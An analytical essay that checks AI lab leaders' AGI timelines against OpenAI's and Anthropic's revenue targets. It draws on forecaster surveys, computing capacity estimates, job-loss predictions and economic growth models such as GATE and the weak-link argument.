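Experts surveyed in spring 2026 expected AGI much later than this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

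The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median is 2047. These medians leave out the 20% chance of no AGI this century, though people often quote them as if they included it. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039, so their overall median is closer to the late 2050s.

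This definition allows AI to cost more than people. A system that did an accountant's work at four times an accountant's salary would qualify, but hardly anyone would buy it, so AGI in this sense could arrive without much effect on revenue. Wording also mattered in a 2023 survey of AI academics, where the median forecast for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

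At the other extreme, Lifland and colleagues estimated in November 2026 that AI able to automate all white-collar work has a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They combined several extrapolations, including ones based on how much AI speeds up researchers and on the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. Most of the extrapolations gave a date of late 2027 or mid-2028 for AI that can replace a lab's best human researchers.

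These forecasters have changed their minds quickly. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, moved from mid-2032 at the end of 2025 to January 2030 by August 2026. AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026. They had good reasons for these changes, mostly that agents had improved faster than they expected. Still, such large shifts within months suggest that the forecasts are highly uncertain.

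### How good past forecasts have been

In October, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it by less (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Progress also outpaced the forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel while its survey was still open. The panel expected AI to reach a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and a model had reached 3.1 hours by early May.

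This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, though it is hard to say by how much. Most of Todd's examples are benchmarks, mathematics and coding, where models can check their answers, and forecasters who were wrong about those may not be equally wrong about all office work. The errors have also varied in size. In a review of forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI found that the median forecast was almost exactly right on two difficult benchmarks, fairly close on two others, and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

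Some revenue forecasts have been too low, and others now look much too high. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualized revenue at the end of 2026, but the labs had $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast for frontier AI revenue was $225 billion, and Wiblin thought in July that the two labs were on track for more than $200 billion by the end of the year. The labs' latest figures add up to only about $131 billion.

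Revenue and AI capability are only loosely connected, as a comparison with the AI 2027 scenario shows. Anthropic was earning at least $65 billion a year in September 2026, when the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion. Yet Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that AI was progressing at 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to 75%. The leading lab therefore earned about 1.7 times as much as in the scenario, with less capable AI, so inferring AGI's arrival from its revenue would have given too early a date.

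### Which timelines fit the targets

Even if both labs hit their 2028 targets exactly, AGI could be two or twenty years away. The next table extends their combined revenue from $350 billion in mid-2028 to the $4 trillion that all remote work would cost at a relative price of 0.2, and to Erdil's $20 trillion.

| Growth after mid-2028 | Revenue reaches $4 trillion | Revenue reaches $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
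| Tenfold a year | 2029 | 2030 |
| Threefold a year | 2030 | 2032 |
| 1.8-fold a year, as in the targets | 2032 | 2035 |
| 1.8-fold at first, slowing by 30% with each doubling | 2035 | 2048 |

The last date in the table is close to the superforecasters' median, and the first few fit what many people at the labs expect, which is AGI within a few years. The table counts only two companies, so the whole industry would reach each threshold sooner. The dates are also for revenue, and AI might be able to do all remote work years before customers pay for that much of it.

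The targets fit best with AGI in the 2030s, because growth at the planned rate would take revenue into the trillions by then without a sudden jump. AGI around 2050 is also compatible with the targets, since AI doesn't need to match people at everything to earn $350 billion. But in that case growth would have to keep slowing after 2028, because at a constant 1.7-fold a year, Anthropic's revenue alone would equal today's world GDP by 2040.

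AGI in 2027 is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's plan. Its models would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, yet its revenue target for 2028, $200 billion, is only 1% of what knowledge workers in rich countries earn. Someone who accepts that timeline should expect Anthropic to beat its target by a wide margin, unless it lacks the computing power to serve customers, competitors force its prices down, or it keeps its best models for its own research.

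## Checking lab leaders' AGI dates against their own revenue plans

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AGI could well arrive in 2027, the hardest date to reconcile with his company's revenue plan. Anthropic plans on $200 billion of revenue in 2028, less than 0.2% of world output, and OpenAI plans on $350 billion in 2030, about 0.3%. These figures seem oddly low if AI will soon equal the best human experts.

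We can test whether a leader's statements fit together in four steps:

1. Take the leader's latest date for a capability, with the definition that goes with it.
2. Add a delay for customers to adopt it, using the leader's own estimate if there is one.
3. Estimate the yearly revenue that the capability would then bring in.
4. Compare this with the company's plan for the same year.

### Amodei's dates and Anthropic's plan

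Amodei calls the AI he expects a "country of geniuses in a data center". Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, quotes Anthropic's definition, which requires "intellectual capabilities matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners" and the ability to use any software that people use for digital work and to interact with the physical world. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*, each data center would have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Anthropic's 2028 revenue target divided by 50 million is $4,000 per genius.

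In the interview, Amodei was 90% confident that this AI would exist within ten years. He also had a hunch, which he put at about 50/50, that it would take only one to two years, or perhaps one to three, which means between early 2027 and early 2029. He was less sure how long the revenue would take to follow. He suggested one or two years and said it could be as long as five, though he doubted it would take that long.

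The third step uses a relative price of 0.2, at which AI could do all the world's remote work for about $4 trillion a year. Anthropic has about a third of the generative AI market, and the same share of $4 trillion would be $1.3 trillion. The table shows when revenue would reach that scale.

| "Country of geniuses" arrives | One-year delay | Two-year delay | Five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Early 2028 | Early 2029 | Early 2032 |
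| Early 2028 | Early 2029 | Early 2030 | Early 2033 |
| Early 2029 | Early 2030 | Early 2031 | Early 2034 |

Anthropic's plan for $200 billion of revenue in 2028 clearly conflicts only with the earliest AGI date combined with the shortest delay, mainly because 2028 is so soon. A revenue figure for 2030 would be much more informative, but none is public.

Amodei did make a prediction about that period. He told Patel that he found it hard to see how there wouldn't be trillions of dollars in AI revenue before 2030. In the slowest case he considered plausible, the "country of geniuses" arrives in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue then takes two years to reach the trillions. Anthropic's current target matches this slow case. (In February the company's best case for 2028 was still only $70 billion, so either Amodei was describing the whole industry or he was already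 more optimistic than his company's plan.)

Generative AI revenue in the trillions of dollars would require faster growth than the labs are planning, but not wildly so. If their targets imply a market of about $580 billion in mid-2028, it would have to grow 2.3-fold a year to reach $2 trillion by the end of 2029, compared with the roughly 1.8-fold a year already needed to meet the 2028 targets. For scale, the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion last year, according to *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026).

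### Why Amodei won't buy more computing power

Patel pressed Amodei on why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if it expected AI to be this valuable. Amodei answered that a lab has to reserve data centers a year or two before it can use them, and that a small error in forecasting demand can bankrupt it.

Amodei used Anthropic as an example. It began 2026 with about $10 billion of annualized revenue, so tenfold growth each year would bring it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. If the company had committed to buying $1 trillion of computing power a year from then on, but revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would have $250 billion to cover the $1 trillion bill. Even with $800 billion of revenue, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". A lab that buys too little loses sales to competitors, but it survives. Anthropic therefore bought enough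 for what he called "pretty strong upside worlds", knowing that it could not serve every customer if growth stayed at tenfold.

Patel objected that a real country of geniuses would not need to wait for customers, because it could start its own companies or work on better AI if drug companies and banks were slow to hire it. Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns, so spending $1 trillion a year on computing would not be much more useful than spending $300 billion. He added that the world could not produce $10 trillion worth of computing power by mid-2027, and that a lab that bought that much would go bankrupt if the geniuses came a year late.

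I think this explains Anthropic's caution well before the geniuses arrive, but less well afterward. Amodei also said that if they existed, "we would know it", and after that the only uncertainty would be how fast customers adopt them. If his account is right, Anthropic should sign much larger computing contracts within months of concluding that it has reached this level.

### Which explanation fits best

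Amodei's main explanation is slow adoption. A developer can set up Claude Code in minutes, but at a large company even this tool has to pass legal, security and compliance checks, and executives have to plan how thousands of developers will use it. Startups adopt it many months sooner. Amodei expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast".

Patel suspects that people blame slow adoption when the real problem is the models' shortcomings. An AI can read a company's entire message history in minutes, and an employer can copy one that has already proved itself, so AI should be easier to take on than a new employee. Yet Patel still pays people to do simple text tasks, such as picking the best clips from a transcript, because models do them at about a seven out of ten and don't improve with months of feedback as an employee would. No compliance department is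 delaying adoption in this case, so the example supports Patel's view. Slow adoption would be the better explanation if revenue from a model kept growing for years after its release, and if companies that had already reorganized around AI spent many times more on it than similar companies that hadn't.

Limited computing power could explain the revenue figure, because Anthropic's projected capacity is close to what it would need to earn $200 billion a year. Amodei described a simplified lab that spends $100 billion a year on computing, uses half of it to serve customers, and earns $150 billion. At that ratio, revenue of $200 billion requires $133 billion of computing. He put the cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity at $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so Anthropic would need 9 to 13 gigawatts. The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) estimates from the company's deals that its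 capacity will grow from 2 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to over 30 by the end of the decade. If capacity grew at a constant rate to 30 gigawatts at the end of 2029, Anthropic would have about 11 in mid-2028.

At the same ratio, 30 gigawatts would support only $450 billion to $675 billion in revenue. Anthropic alone would need much more computing power or much higher revenue per gigawatt to earn trillions before 2030. Amodei roughly estimated that the whole industry would have 300 gigawatts in 2029, at a cost of $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. His forecast of trillions in revenue therefore makes more sense for all AI companies combined.

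But Anthropic decided how much capacity to order partly based on the revenue it expected, so the match between its capacity and its target may only show that the company planned consistently. If a shortage of computing power limits revenue, customers should face rising prices and rationing. The evidence is mixed. Rents for older chips rose in 2026, but Anthropic cut its prices in the third quarter.

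A deliberately cautious plan would also explain the gap. We would expect a company with such a plan to beat it often and then raise it, as Anthropic has done since November 2025. Its target also matches the slow case that Amodei described. However, a company merely surprised by demand would have the same record, so the stronger test is whether Anthropic keeps beating its plans now that it has raised them so much.

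Another possibility is that the plan already allows for the chance of a breakthrough. Suppose Amodei's odds imply a 30% chance that the geniuses arrive by mid-2027, and that a year later they bring Anthropic $1.3 trillion. If revenue would otherwise be $200 billion, the average is

0.3 × $1.3 trillion + 0.7 × $200 billion = $530 billion

In this example, then, a probability-weighted average would be more than twice the target. The target makes sense as a median, because there is a 70% chance that the breakthrough comes too late to affect 2028 revenue. Anthropic could confirm that the target is a median by publishing a range with a very high upper end.

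Finally, Amodei may not mean the dates literally. He calls the early date a hunch and wouldn't be surprised to be wrong by a year or two. He says his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested 2026 or perhaps 2027, so the window has moved back somewhat. If it keeps moving back as the dates approach, or if Anthropic declares success under a weaker definition, we should take the dates less seriously.

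Amodei's past predictions have mostly come true in a narrow sense. In 2023 he expected that within three years, people would find it hard to tell a model from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agrees that this happened, but he had assumed such a system would automate much of white-collar work, which it didn't. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He says this came true at Anthropic and some of its customers, but that many people wrongly took it to mean companies would need 90% fewer engineers. This record suggests that he means what he says about capability, and that readers should be careful about inferring economic effects from his predictions.

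Other statements suggest that Anthropic's leaders believe in rapid progress. Amodei estimated in February that AI coding models made the company's work 15% to 20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. By June his estimate was 20% to 30%, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026). Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, thinks there is a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement (Clark, in *Import AI 455*). Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making that kind of self-improvement the core of its business plan. In September, Amodei called the pace of AI development a "warning sign" and said "We need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

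Amodei's statements are consistent with Anthropic's plan if the plan describes a cautious case and revenue lags capability by at least a year or two. If Anthropic has its country of geniuses in early 2027 and earns only $200 billion in 2028, he will have been right about the technology, but adoption will have been slower than in the fastest case he considered.

### Altman's automated researcher and OpenAI's plan

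Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given dates for narrower capabilities. In October 2025 he said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the first goal. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that the company defines the intern as a system that can handle "well-defined research tasks" assigned by people, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. The company also said it was making strong progress toward the March 2028 goal. Constantin's *'We now have an AI research intern'* (2026) reports that Altman repeated at a conference later that month that OpenAI now had its research intern. OpenAI judged its own success, but the definition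 is modest and the claim is believable given how well current models do on week-long software tasks.

An automated AI researcher would not directly bring in much money. If the world's AI labs employ 20,000 researchers at $1 million each (a guess), replacing all of them would save $20 billion a year. Most of the value would come later, as the automated researchers produced better models for everyone else. Altman has said that OpenAI is betting on AI that can automate science and "create huge value" (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports*).

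OpenAI's plan shows no sign of this effect. The company expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, in line with Altman's hint to a podcast host that it could reach $100 billion that year. Revenue then has to grow by an average of about 49% a year to reach $350 billion in 2030, so OpenAI plans for its growth to slow sharply around the time it expects to automate its own research. At that rate, revenue would be about $157 billion in 2028. If it then doubled every year, it would reach $630 billion in 2030, and if it tripled every year, it would reach $1.4 trillion.

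This is a bigger mismatch than Anthropic's, because an automated researcher that arrived in March 2028 would have more than two years to affect 2030 revenue. Altman's date and OpenAI's plan are consistent if automating research speeds up progress only modestly, or if better models take more than two years to bring in much more money. OpenAI's run rate stayed flat in the two months after it announced the research intern, which is some evidence for a delay. Altman has also acknowledged that a shortage of computing power could hold revenue below forecasts. But someone who expects automated research to lead to AGI within months should think OpenAI's 2030 target is far too low.

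### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's leaders have mostly given later dates. Co-founder Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that there was about a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, defining AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. Shane Legg, another co-founder, has long given a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, but he means "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, a much lower bar than matching a Nobel Prize winner. Clark describes DeepMind as the most cautious of the three labs about automating AI research.

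We can't complete the test for Google DeepMind because its parent, Alphabet, has not published a long-range target for AI revenue. Alphabet took in more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, and it could earn a lot from AI without reporting the money separately. If AGI arrived in 2030 and raised revenue one to five years later, the increase would come in 2031 to 2035, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans end. Hassabis's date is therefore compatible with steady growth at Alphabet through 2030. Legg's is too, if minimal AGI is expensive to run or takes a few years to spread.

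### Forecasts of job losses

In May 2025 Amodei also warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. Huxiu reports that in June 2026 he still expected AI to replace many of these jobs within one to five years. He wants governments to prepare for this and companies to use AI to do more with the same staff.

The revenue targets are high enough to be consistent with job losses on this scale. If the United States has 15 million entry-level white-collar workers who each cost $60,000 a year, half of them cost $450 billion a year. At a relative price of 0.2, the two labs' combined target for 2028 implies that AI will replace about $500 billion of American labor. That would cause this many job losses only if nearly all the replaced work were entry-level and employers cut jobs instead of producing more.

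Amodei's unemployment forecast fits Anthropic's own economic scenarios less well. Unemployment at the start of 2030 is 4.6% in the substantial scenario, which most closely matches the labs' revenue targets, and 11.9% in the extreme one. So an investor who accepts both the revenue targets and his forecast must believe AI will put more people out of work than Anthropic's model implies for that much revenue.

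Altman has become more optimistic about jobs. In May 2026 he said a jobs apocalypse was unlikely and that he had been wrong to expect AI to wipe out entire categories of jobs, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and said "I'm delighted to be wrong about this". The same week, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah warned of "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labor on a very large scale.

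Some evidence supported Altman's new view. Axios reports that job openings for software engineers on the hiring site Indeed had risen more than 18% in a year, while all openings had fallen 4.3%, even though coding is what AI does best. Amodei allows for this. He told Patel that software engineers may move on to managing AI and other higher-level work even when AI can do everything they do today, though he expects demand for them to fall by 90% eventually.

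Altman backed away only from his view on jobs. OpenAI repeated its March 2028 date four months later. His revised view fits OpenAI's revenue plan better, because a company that expects AI to help most workers rather than replace them has less reason to expect trillions of dollars in revenue from employers' payrolls by 2030.

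## Testing the targets against faster transformation

If AI improves as fast as Amodei thinks it might, both labs' revenue plans could be much too low. AI might replace remote workers outright, speed up its own development, or raise the growth rate of the whole economy. The total AI market implied by the labs' 2028 targets, about $580 billion, is a useful benchmark for each case.

### AI that replaces remote workers

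AI that could do everything a remote employee does would compete for the pay of everyone who works entirely on a computer, so

revenue = pay for remote-capable work × share done by AI × relative price

Erdil puts that pay at about $20 trillion a year worldwide. The table gives yearly revenue for all AI sellers together.

| Share of remote work done by AI | Relative price 0.05 | Relative price 0.2 | Relative price 0.5 |
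|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 billion | $200 billion | $500 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $400 billion | $1 trillion |
| 25% | $250 billion | $1 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 50% | $500 billion | $2 trillion | $5 trillion |

About $200 billion of the labs' combined 2028 revenue would pay for work that AI does in place of people. That matches AI doing 5% of remote work at a relative price of 0.2, meaning a fifth of what the same human labor costs. If AI did a quarter of all remote work at that price, revenue from it would be $1 trillion. At a relative price of 0.05, it would be only $250 billion, so very cheap AI could replace five times as much labor as the targets imply while raising this revenue by only 25%.

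Reaching a quarter within two years would be hard even for very capable AI. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used a language model to classify the tasks in American jobs and found that people can do 34% of them remotely, but all five of the most important tasks could be done remotely in only 13% of occupations. Most employers therefore couldn't replace a person with an AI without splitting up the job and giving the in-person parts to someone else.

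The supply of chips also limits revenue. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses forecasts of memory shipments to estimate how many agents the chips made through 2027 could run. For the most capable models, the estimate is 33 million to 171 million agents at once, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. An agent working nonstop costs about $50,000 a year at the rate of the 19-day MirrorCode run, so if all these agents worked nonstop, they would bring in $1.7 trillion to $8.6 trillion a year.

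However, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. A quarter of the total would support $410 billion to $2.1 trillion in sales if none of it were used for training. At the low end, a chip shortage would keep the labs' sales close to their 2028 targets however good their models were.

### AI research that speeds up its own progress

Automated researchers would raise a lab's revenue mainly by bringing better models to market sooner. If revenue responds to benchmark scores only as weakly as Anthropic's target implies, it grows tenfold for every 64 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the August pace of 15 points a year, Anthropic's run rate would then rise from $81 billion in October 2026 to $200 billion in mid-2028. It would reach about $490 billion by mid-2028 at 30 points a year, and about $1.2 trillion at 45 points.

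Doubling the pace of progress squares the growth multiple, so even a modest speedup in research would make the target look low. If METR's central estimate for Anthropic is right, the pace may already have doubled, though the estimate's range also includes almost no speedup.

Economists disagree about how quickly AI could transform the economy. Anton Korinek, who leads economic research at Anthropic, warns that fully automated AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years (Cole, 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*). Yet in the scenarios Korinek and colleagues published the same month, faster research adds well under 1% to labor productivity by 2030, even in the extreme case. In their model, physical tasks such as experiments slow research down. The model also leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up, so the paper calls its estimate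 a likely lower bound.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) raises another problem. Two identical factories make twice as many cars as one, but two research teams that write the same paper produce only one useful result. A lab with a million automated researchers would have to divide the work among them and combine the results, and nobody knows how well that would go. I expect this to limit the speedup well before a lab runs out of things to research.

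### How growth could become explosive

Economists usually call growth explosive when output rises by more than 30% a year. The basic argument is that people are the one input the economy can't quickly make more of. In the simplest task-based model, which follows the economist Joseph Zeira, output Y depends on technology A, machines K and workers L:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here α is the share of tasks that machines do. Part of each year's output goes into new machines, which raise the next year's output. The larger α is, the less the fixed number of workers holds this process back. In the long run,

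growth in output per person = growth in A ÷ (1 − α)

If technology (A) improves by 1.2% a year and machines do 40% of tasks, output per person grows 2% a year, roughly as it does now. Growth rises to 4% if machines do 70% of tasks, 12% at 90% and 24% at 95%. If machines do everything, output is proportional to the number of machines, and growth keeps accelerating as long as technology improves. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, analyzes when growth could accelerate this way, in producing both goods and ideas.

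Adding feedback from research lowers the threshold a lot. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which automating 13% of tasks is enough. But the column points out that the model's formula for combining tasks rules out bottlenecks by assumption.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls such results a trivial consequence of a knife-edge assumption. If machines and AI fall even slightly short of replacing all human input, diminishing returns eventually set in and growth stays finite. That is a good objection to infinite growth, but it matters less for the 2030s. In the simple model, 95% automation still gives 24% growth a year, more than enough to make the labs' targets irrelevant.

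If the US economy grew 15% in a year instead of 2%, the extra output would be worth about $4.2 trillion. If AI sellers captured 20% of it, one such year would add around $850 billion to their annual revenue from American customers alone. This estimate is probably somewhat high, because part of the extra output would come from ordinary investment.

### The GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to connect AI development to this kind of growth. In the model, investment in chips and research increases computing power, which lets AI do more tasks. The resulting digital workers raise output, some of which pays for more chips. A single planner decides how much to invest to maximize people's lifetime welfare.

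The planner invests heavily in computing long before AI earns much, because full automation would be so valuable. This investment can exceed 10% of world GDP, or $12 trillion a year. Spending on that scale makes sense only if AI eventually earns at least as much each year, which is about 20 times the market implied by the labs' 2028 targets. In the United States, investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, double the earlier level.

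Growth in the model rises to between 2 and 20 times its usual 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks, but that exceeding 30% requires AI to automate 50% to 70% of them. They also tested a less aggressive version of the model, in which AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. Growth in that version was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

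If AI actually did 30% of the world's paid work at a relative price of 0.2, it would bring in about $3 trillion a year, based on Potlogea and Ho's figure of $50 trillion for world labor pay.

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin criticized the model on their podcast. Its default settings produce 23% world growth in 2027, which both gave odds of about one in a thousand. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, also called the curve that turns computing power into automation arbitrary. They objected that one number describes how easily any task can stand in for any other, so that trimming a hedge and driving a bus are as interchangeable as any other pair. (Fradkin conceded that macroeconomists make this kind of assumption all the time.)

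Potlogea and Ho agree that 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely and treat GATE as a qualitative guide. They add that some AI researchers think it is too conservative, because it leaves out progress in other technologies and doesn't allow AI software to improve explosively without more chips. But GATE also calculated that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, and actual investment was a tiny fraction of that. I think it's more likely that the model leaves out something important than that investors were badly wrong. It probably omits robots and the time firms need to adopt AI, among other things.

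### The weak-link argument

Skeptics of explosive growth think the tasks left to people will limit total output. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because of one faulty part, however good the others were. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. The US economy nevertheless kept growing at about 2% a year.

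The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily the economy can use more of one task in place of another. Suppose AI makes a share a of all tasks, measured by cost, almost free. If σ is below 1 and nothing else changes,

largest possible increase in output = (1 ÷ (1 − a))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| Share of tasks almost free | Output limit if σ = 0.5 | Output limit if σ = 0.25 |
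|---|---|---|
| 34% | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.2 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 4.6 times |

Korinek and colleagues use σ = 0.5, and *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026) assumes an even lower value. It finds that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people, so growth speeds up as machines take over more tasks. But most of the gains come late. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

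With GATE's default σ of about 0.6, the formula implies that making 30% of tasks free could raise output to at most about 1.7 times its original level. Growth of 20% a year would reach that limit in three years. Extra capital would raise the limit somewhat, but the model's very fast growth can continue only if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly.

According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Jones and Tonetti project that AI will raise output by about 4% by 2040 and perhaps cause a detectable growth explosion after 2100. Four percent of the US economy is $1.3 trillion, so AI sellers would earn about $260 billion a year if they captured 20% of the gain. The labs' 2028 targets imply about $290 billion from American customers, if half the market is in the United States. The targets therefore imply that AI will produce roughly this gain 12 years early.

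Weak links could hurt the labs in another way, because people spend a smaller share of their money on things that become abundant. Farming became much more productive and is now only 1% to 2% of the US economy. With σ = 0.5, if the price of a kind of work fell by 99%, its share of spending would fall by about 90%.

### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are exploding but doubt that growth will follow. They were responding to forecasts such as Amodei's that AI could raise growth to 10% or 15% a year. In their view, double-digit growth needs all of these conditions:

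1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, even though they also want personal service, scarce physical goods and other things AI can't fully produce.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research and technology advances explosively.

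If the five conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 17%. But they are related, since AI good enough to automate research would also speed up automation elsewhere. It also isn't clear that all five are necessary. GATE produces growth above 20% with no progress in technologies other than AI, so the fifth isn't necessary in that model.

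Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about how large the economy would become before thinking about its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7% a year. One that grows 16.6% a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. They consider annual growth of 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they say it isn't a forecast.

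Even under that baseline, the labs' targets could be too low. Three years of 4.5% growth instead of 2% would add about $2.4 trillion to annual US output. If AI caused all of that increase and AI sellers captured 20% of it, they would earn around $490 billion a year from American customers, well above the $290 billion in the 2028 targets. The labs could therefore beat their targets without explosive growth, provided the faster growth starts soon.

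Moll has bet $40,000 on this view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a wager in which three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 in total against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter through 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its highest level up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't count. The odds imply a 20% chance, but MacAskill's side should want a better chance than that, because they would win money only in a world where everyone is much richer. Moll could also win the bet despite double-digit growth, for example if growth reached 12%.

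### Replies from those who expect acceleration

The main reply to the weak-link argument is that tasks substitute for one another more easily than it assumes. Epoch AI's remote-work article estimates that if AI multiplied the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000, US output would roughly double with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and grow more than tenfold with σ = 10. For σ = 0.5, the formula gives 1.5 times the original output, or 1.9 times if half of the displaced workers move to in-person tasks.

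The article favors the high value, partly because US GDP fell by only 9.2% in early 2020, when about a third of workers suddenly moved to remote work. I think this is weak evidence because those people did much the same jobs from home, while nurses and warehouse staff kept working in person. The pandemic therefore hardly tested whether the economy could replace in-person work. The article also cites a review of 682 estimates for skilled and unskilled labor, which suggests a value near 4 after correcting for publication bias. This evidence is better, but it comes from ordinary changes in the workforce and might not hold for a thousandfold increase.

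Price data offer some support for the labs' targets. As tokens have become cheaper, customers have bought enough more of them to raise total spending, the opposite of what happened when food became cheaper. This pattern could change once AI does most of the work people want from it.

Others dispute the pace of automation. Even in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, in which every kind of machine improves as quickly as computer chips, growth reaches only 13% by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then because it forecasts much earlier automation. The two sides partly agree on the mechanism, since output also rises steeply in Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model once AI can do nearly everything. They disagree about whether AI will reach that point in the 2030s or several decades later. For physical work, the timing depends heavily on robots.

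### Early signs that revenue will overshoot

GDP will probably be a late sign of faster transformation. Revenue and computing data come out sooner. Official statistics also miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that this has lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points and that the gap could widen to 2 points by 2028.

**Growth that doesn't slow.** The labs' plans imply that their combined run rate will rise from about $131 billion now to roughly $260 billion at the end of 2027 and $350 billion in mid-2028. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach about $450 billion by the end of 2027. A single strong quarter would be weak evidence, but a run rate that passed $350 billion and was still tripling every year would be hard to reconcile with either lab's plan. At that pace, it would exceed $1 trillion a year later.

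**Rising revenue per unit of computing power.** If the labs' plans are right, computing power should grow faster than revenue. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while the labs plan for revenue to grow about 1.8-fold a year. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that capacity for running agents grew even faster, 4.6-fold in a year, because chips also became better at running them. If that continued and revenue followed the plans, revenue per unit of agent capacity would fall by about 60% a year.

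Steady or rising revenue per unit would be a sign of faster transformation, especially if it lasted while chips became plentiful. During a shortage, it could just reflect high prices. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so this sign may be hard to interpret for a while.

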